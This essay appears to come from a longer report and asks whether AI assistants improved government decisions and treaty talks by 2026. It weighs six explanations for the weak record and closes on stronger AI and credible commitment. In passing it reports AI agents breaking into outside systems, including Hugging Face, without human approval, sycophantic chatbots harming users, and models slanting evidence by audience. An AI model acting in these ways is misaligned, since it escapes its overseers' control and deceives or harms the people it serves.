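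Heads of delegation to the plastics treaty talks met informally in Bangkok for four days in September 2026. News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reports that 14 Pacific island states, represented by Fiji, asked for a treaty that covers plastic from production to disposal. The chair, Julio Cordano, thought afterwards that a deal was possible at the next formal session in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that countries were still divided over production limits in December.

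Talks on chemicals, a closely related subject, went better. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments and other participants adopted the first indicators of progress under a global framework on chemicals agreed in 2023. They also approved two programmes to help countries and industries carry it out, and extended its fund so it can pay out money until 2035, according to allAfrica's *Gestion des produits chimiques* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so a country with a large chemical industry could accept it without agreeing to produce less.

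Governments concluded voluntary agreements in these years, but also a difficult binding one, the high seas treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside any country's control. They adopted it in June 2023 after almost two decades of discussion, and enough of them had ratified it by 2025 for it to take effect in January 2026. Most of those two decades passed before AI assistants existed, so the treaty provides little evidence about whether AI helps.

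### Whether anyone used AI in the talks

In the pandemic and plastics talks, AI was at most an aid, and little public information exists about whether delegates used it. Some probably did, because diplomats in other settings use assistants to translate, summarise and draft. Small delegations might gain the most. An official from a Pacific island following several simultaneous negotiations could ask an assistant what changed in the latest draft and which changes would hurt her country.

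An AI assistant could make a treaty fairer without speeding up the talks. If it helps a negotiator find three clauses to object to, the talks may take longer, but she would still have been right to use it. An observer who measured only missed deadlines would count the delay as a failure of AI.

Earlier negotiations give a rough idea of how long agreements take without assistants. WHO members took four years, from 1999 to 2003, to agree on a tobacco treaty. They also took four years, from 2007 to 2011, to agree on how to share influenza viruses and vaccines, after Indonesia refused to share bird-flu samples because it expected that it could not afford the resulting vaccine. The pandemic agreement took about three and a half years, but its annex will bring the total to almost five and a half if members meet the new target.

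These figures contain no evidence that assistants made agreement much faster. They don't rule out a modest benefit, because a pandemic treaty may be harder to negotiate than a tobacco treaty, and COVID-19 had made it both more urgent and more bitterly disputed. Assistants were also not widely available for the first year or so of the pandemic negotiations.

The record more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that having capable assistants available was not enough for governments to meet these deadlines, even on pandemics, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome.

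In the AI cases, the technology's effect as the subject of agreements and pledges is much easier to see than its effect as an adviser. Agents that broke into outside systems led to the White House accord and gave Washington and Beijing a reason to want an incident channel. Competition between developers contributed to the loss of Anthropic's pledge. None of these effects required anyone to ask an assistant for advice.

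### The decline that began before 2023

A few negotiations cannot show whether governance as a whole improved or worsened. Indices are designed to measure this, and some were falling long before ChatGPT appeared. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties in every country, found that global freedom declined in 2024 for the 19th year in a row. It also counts how many countries declined and improved each year.

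| Year | Countries that declined | Countries that improved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73 | 28 | 45 |
| 2021 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 2022 | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| 2023 | 52 | 21 | 31 |
| 2024 | 60 | 34 | 26 |

Freedom declined at about the same pace before and after assistants spread. Countries where it declined outnumbered those where it improved by an average of 27 from 2020 to 2022 and 28.5 in the next two years. Starting the count in 2022 would suggest a sudden collapse, because that year was unusual. Assistants did not visibly reverse the decline or speed it up, but two years are too few to detect a small effect, and the count gives a slight change in one country the same weight as a coup in another.

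V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is. It estimates that the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from under half in 2012 to 72% in 2022, and was still 72% in 2024. Much of the rise came from V-Dem's decision to reclassify India, which has nearly 18% of the world's population, as an autocracy. The share can jump when one large country is reclassified, then stay level while conditions get worse in many others, so the pause after 2022 is not evidence that AI helped.

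Both indices mainly measure freedom and democracy, which few people would expect an assistant in a ministry to improve. The World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness is more relevant because it covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking. But for most of the indicator's history, the Bank has rescaled scores to average zero across countries every year. Under that method, if assistants had made every government better by the same amount, no country's score would have changed.

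The indicator can still show one country gaining on another, but only roughly. Scores run from about −2.5 to 2.5, with a typical standard error of around 0.2, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 could easily be noise. Assistants would have to help early adopters much more than late ones for the difference to show in the scores.

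## Competing explanations of the record

By the end of 2026 many officials had capable assistants, but hardly anyone could name a major decision that an assistant had improved. Six explanations could account for this. They compete because they imply different results if the models improved and nothing else changed, although several could be true at once or hold for different tasks.

### Institutions adopt slowly

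The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this explanation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but over decades. In slides of the same title, based on the essay, Narayanan splits the process into four stages: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Better models do little to speed up the last stage.

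Adapting to a new technology can take a long time, as it did when factories switched from steam to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A ministry that uses an assistant to write its usual briefing notes faster has similarly adopted a new tool without reorganizing its work.

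Narayanan's slides suggest that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their estimate of the resulting rise in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, implies that AI makes those hours 25% more productive. Even if a government used AI for 3.5% of its working hours and got twice that productivity gain in each, its output would rise by less than 2%, too little for a governance index to detect.

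*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives an example of people not using a capability they already have. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But some delays in adoption are easy to remove. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose between models automatically.

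Slow adoption fits the evidence from government offices well. Nearly 60% of American agencies' AI projects were still pilots or had not been deployed, and Irish rules kept assistants out of cabinet papers. If slow adoption is the main explanation, outcomes should improve first in agencies that adopted AI early and then changed how they work. It fits the failed treaties less well, since new office procedures would not make oil exporters want a limit on plastic production.

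Institutions may also need more than time to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious. Such an institution will not improve until somebody reforms it, however much practice its staff get.

A long delay before a technology raises productivity doesn't guarantee a large gain. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification helped economists predict the delayed gains from information technology, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom that information technology eventually produced faded disappointingly early.

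### Knowledge was never the constraint

Perhaps governments mostly knew which policies would help but chose others, because the people in charge gained from those choices or feared the people whom better policies would hurt. If so, better advice would leave ministers better informed without changing their decisions.

Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, observe that researchers who want to improve democracy with AI make many assumptions, often unstated, about why democracy fails. A designer who assumes that governments fail for lack of information will build a tool that supplies it. If governments instead fail because a powerful group benefits, the tool may work perfectly without fixing the problem.

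The British probation reform fits this explanation, because staff warned ministers about it in advance. The plastics talks fit too, because oil exporters know what a production limit would cost them. A commenter under *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* said that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each hire 10,000 philosophers and other scholars to work on the problems that alignment leaves open, and that none has done so. The numbers are a guess, but these organizations wouldn't need better advice to start hiring.

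Knowledge does sometimes matter. The Estonian government did not intend its gambling-tax mistake, and doctors treating the first Ebola patients in 2026 would have wanted to know which disease their patients had. Knowledge can also change incentives. If only the minister sees a forecast that three towns will flood, she can ignore it without political consequences, but if the towns' residents see it too, ignoring it may lose her the election.

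The incentives explanation is easy to overuse, since almost any ignored report looks like a case of bad incentives. A minister who ignored a report may not have read it, or may have had good reason to doubt it. Good evidence for the explanation would be a record that the minister understood and accepted the advice but still chose otherwise. If incentives are the main obstacle, such cases should become more common as advice improves, and decisions should change mainly after a scandal, an election or a new law changes who bears the consequences of a mistake.

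### Equal help cancels out

AI may help everyone involved in a dispute without changing the result. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning a case. An outcome often depends on doing better than the other side. If AI helps both sides equally, they may do more legal work for the same result.

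A standard economic model of contests shows how completely the gain can disappear. Suppose two companies compete for a permit worth V to each. Company A submits a pages of argument, company B submits b pages, and every page costs c. A's chance of winning is a ÷ (a + b). If each company chooses the number of pages that is best for it given the other's choice,

pages from each company = V ÷ (4 × c)
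spending by each company = V ÷ 4.

The cost of a page does not appear in the second line. If the permit is worth £400,000 and a page costs £100, each company writes 1,000 pages, spends £100,000 and wins half the time. If AI halves the cost of a page, each company writes 2,000 pages but still spends £100,000 and wins half the time. The official must now read 4,000 pages instead of 2,000.

If company A alone used AI, it would win two-thirds of the time. Each company therefore has a good reason to use AI, although the advantage disappears once both do.

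Something similar may have happened in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the sides exchange documents. Digital search made documents easier to review, but there were also many more of them. A side could demand far too many documents, or bury the useful ones among thousands of irrelevant ones. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the sides produced over 1,000 pages for each page shown at trial. Among large American companies, average litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to say how much of the increase was due to digitisation.

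Regulators and companies are often in contests like this, as are rival delegations at a treaty conference. If cancellation is the main explanation, submissions should get longer while results stay the same, and AI should help most with tasks that have no opponent, such as finding mistakes in a bill. The contest model ignores the possibility that better arguments from both sides could help the official make the right decision. Cancellation also can't explain failures where nobody was competing, such as the American government not issuing its promised guidance on DNA screening.

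### AI adds work and harm

An institution can fall further behind even as AI makes it more productive, if AI also increases its workload. Suppose a council receives 100 complaints a week and spends an hour on each. An assistant cuts the time per complaint by 20%, but residents' own assistants raise the number of complaints by 50%. The council now needs 150 × 0.8 = 120 hours a week. To handle the complaints in the original 100 hours, it would have to cut the time per complaint by a third.

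Extra work is hardest to absorb when it all has to pass through one person. Curl and colleagues expect that if AI floods the courts with legal work, judges will probably take longer to decide or delegate more to their assistants, so decisions will be slower or worse. Many ministers are in a similar position.

AI has also created new risks for governments to deal with, including toxins redesigned to escape DNA screening and agents that break into computer systems. But the modest rise in Transport for London's information requests suggests that the added burden is easy to exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not materialised, while sycophantic chatbots had surprised most observers by harming some users' mental health.

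This explanation is compatible with the premise, since assistants may be helping while the dangers grow faster than the help. But it weakens the claim that other work can wait, because restricting harmful uses of AI might then do more good than waiting for better assistants. If added work and harm are the main problem, offices protected from mass-produced submissions should improve more than offices exposed to them.

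### The models were not good or trusted enough

This explanation suits defenders of the premise best, because developers are already working on the remedy. A model can also become useful quite suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and errors at each step are independent.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An official would have to check everything done by a model that was 95% reliable, which might take longer than doing the work herself. A few more percentage points of reliability could therefore matter more than all the earlier progress, so years of weak results would not rule out rapid improvement later.

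The evidence on judgement supports this explanation. Models forecast the effects of a decision poorly, and some assessed the evidence differently depending on which politician would read it. But in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, people using the models did badly even though the models did well by themselves. Radiology is a longer-running example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show radiology jobs projected to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified a capability in which radiologists still beat AI. Growing demand for scans could be part of the reason, but the example shows that AI's ability to match people on a job's main task does not determine what happens to the job.

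Officials and the public may also distrust a trustworthy model. In an August 2025 survey cited by Stokel-Walker, only 29% of British people trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly. A minister who defers to an AI system could lose political support even when the system is right, and a better model would not immediately change that.

If weak models were the main obstacle, each big improvement in the models should lead to better decisions soon after officials get it, even in departments that have not reorganised. Late adopters with new models should overtake early adopters still using old ones. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, the early adopters should stay ahead, because they would have had longer to learn.

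### Governance improved, but nobody measured it

Assistants may have improved thousands of small decisions without anybody noticing, especially where departments kept no record of how officials used them. Prevented failures are also hard to count, since a regulator that prevents a scandal usually cannot prove it would have happened. Narayanan's slides list a different measure for each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a tool helps its users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. Governments have plenty of benchmarks and surveys, but few measures of the later effects.

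Some failures, such as a treaty missing its deadline, are obvious even when measurement is poor. AI companies and the officials who buy their products also have strong reasons to publicise successes, so a major improvement would probably have become known. Small improvements in routine work could easily have gone unnoticed, but so could small harms, such as a summary that left out the one important objection. Missing data are therefore a reason to be less certain, but are not by themselves evidence that assistants helped.

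Researchers could test this explanation by asking independent experts to judge old files from before and after departments adopted an assistant, without telling them the dates. If assistants helped without anyone noticing, the later decisions should be better, and the improvement should be larger in departments that used them heavily.

### What the next two years could show

| Main explanation | What to expect by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
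|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Outcomes improve first in agencies that adopted early and reorganised | Those agencies do no better than similar late adopters |
| Incentives and power | Advice improves but decisions stay the same, unless the people deciding face new incentives | Officials often follow AI advice that is costly to them |
| Equal help | Disputes involve more work but end the same way, while tasks without opponents improve | Disputes end sooner and more fairly when both sides have AI |
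| Added work and harm | Offices protected from mass-produced submissions improve most | Protected and exposed offices improve equally |
| Weak or untrusted models | Decisions improve soon after officials get a better model, even in late-adopting agencies | Officials use and trust much better models but decide as before |
| Unmeasured improvement | Reviews of old files find that decisions had already improved | Large reviews find no difference |

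Slow adoption is the hardest of these explanations to refute by 2028, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Unless they specified an earlier sign of progress, such as early adopters outperforming others, their explanation would fit any poor result for a generation.

A government could get clearer evidence about incentives by randomly dividing its safety-inspection offices into four groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would get an assistant that ranks sites by danger, the third would have to publish its reasons whenever it left a site with a known fault uninspected, and the fourth would get both the assistant and the duty to publish. If the inspectors mainly lacked knowledge, the assistant alone should help them find more of the dangerous faults. If they mainly lacked a reason to act, the duty to publish should make the larger difference, and the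 assistant should add little without it. The result might not apply to ministers, who often have stronger reasons for ignoring advice.

### Whether much stronger AI would differ in kind

The defenders' main reply is that none of this matters much, because superintelligent AI would be different in kind from an assistant. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

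*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they infer too much from slow beginnings. A transformation can start gradually and still be unlike anything earlier technologies caused. This is correct, but it shows only that such a transformation is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

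In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock the hope that highly capable AI will dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions" like the alchemists' universal solvent. They think it is a mistake to see large models as future agents with their own motives. But an AI system doesn't need its own motives to do work that people used to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took many steps that no person had approved.

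Past forecasts give some reason to doubt confident claims about institutions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but his case shows that someone can predict AI's capabilities accurately without foreseeing how people will use them.

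The reply is more persuasive with an example of something stronger AI could do that assistants cannot. It might invent technologies that make an agreement easier or unnecessary. If AI found a cheap material that replaced plastic and rotted harmlessly, small islands would no longer need oil exporters to accept a production limit. The prospect of substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals similarly made it easier for governments to agree on restrictions. New technology can therefore overcome bad incentives by changing what people gain, without persuading anyone. But it may create new losers who resist it, and people still have to use it. The Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 lasted almost two years even though there was a vaccine that worked.

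Stronger AI could also act at scale. Instead of helping one inspector write notes, it could read every inspection record in the country and handle most cases from start to finish. This would answer much of the problem of slow adoption, since an agency would not have to retrain thousands of people, and it could clear the backlog of complaints. The remaining limit would be the work that people kept for themselves. If h is the share of the original time that goes to human decisions, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

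1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

Suppose a licence takes 100 days, 40 of which go to hearings and human decisions. If AI does the other work ten times faster, the licence takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could only cut the total to 40 days, which is 2.5 times faster. To go further, the government would have to let AI make the decisions. It might reasonably do so for parking permits and refuse to for evictions or war. A more intelligent AI would not settle who should have that authority.

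The most important candidate for coordination is credible commitment. In the two AI developers' dilemma, both were better off if both delayed, but each did better by releasing. Suppose developer A could use an AI system that it could not override to bind itself to delay if and only if B delays. B would then get 3 points by delaying and 1 by releasing, so it would delay. Giving A better advice could not achieve this. B would have to be able to verify the system, but stronger AI might help build systems that are secure enough.

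The same ability to commit credibly would also let a developer make binding demands. A could instead bind itself to delay only if B delays and also hands over something worth 1.5 points. B would accept, because it would keep 1.5 points instead of the 1 it gets if both release, and A would end up with 4.5. B's AI would therefore look for a way to bind B first. If both developers bound themselves to such demands at the same time, neither would meet the other's terms and both would release. Credible commitment makes agreement possible but does not ensure that the parties reach one or that it is fair.

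Stronger AI could thus largely remove the limits of weak models, and might remove much of the delay and extra work. It would do less about incentives, or about both sides getting equal help, as long as it obeys users whose interests conflict. In the permit contest, each company would still spend a quarter of the permit's value even if pages became a thousand times cheaper. Two very capable systems might do better by predicting the result and recommending that the companies split that value at the start. This would work if both companies trusted the prediction and neither thought it could get more by threatening a long and costly fight.

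If one company or country has much stronger AI than the others, it might not need to settle. The conflict would then end because that side could impose its terms, which is one of the dangers AI was supposed to help prevent.

Defenders can avoid this problem by assuming that the AI would serve everyone. Michael Dickens, in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, grants that an aligned superintelligence might handle the remaining problems better than people would, even if nobody directed it to. A commenter on the essay suggested that a "consensus-aligned" superintelligence could prevent the use of AI in wars. But someone would have to decide whose consensus counted. Rival states would also have to give the system control and stop building competitors to it, which would be a far larger concession than any required by the treaties they have failed to finish.
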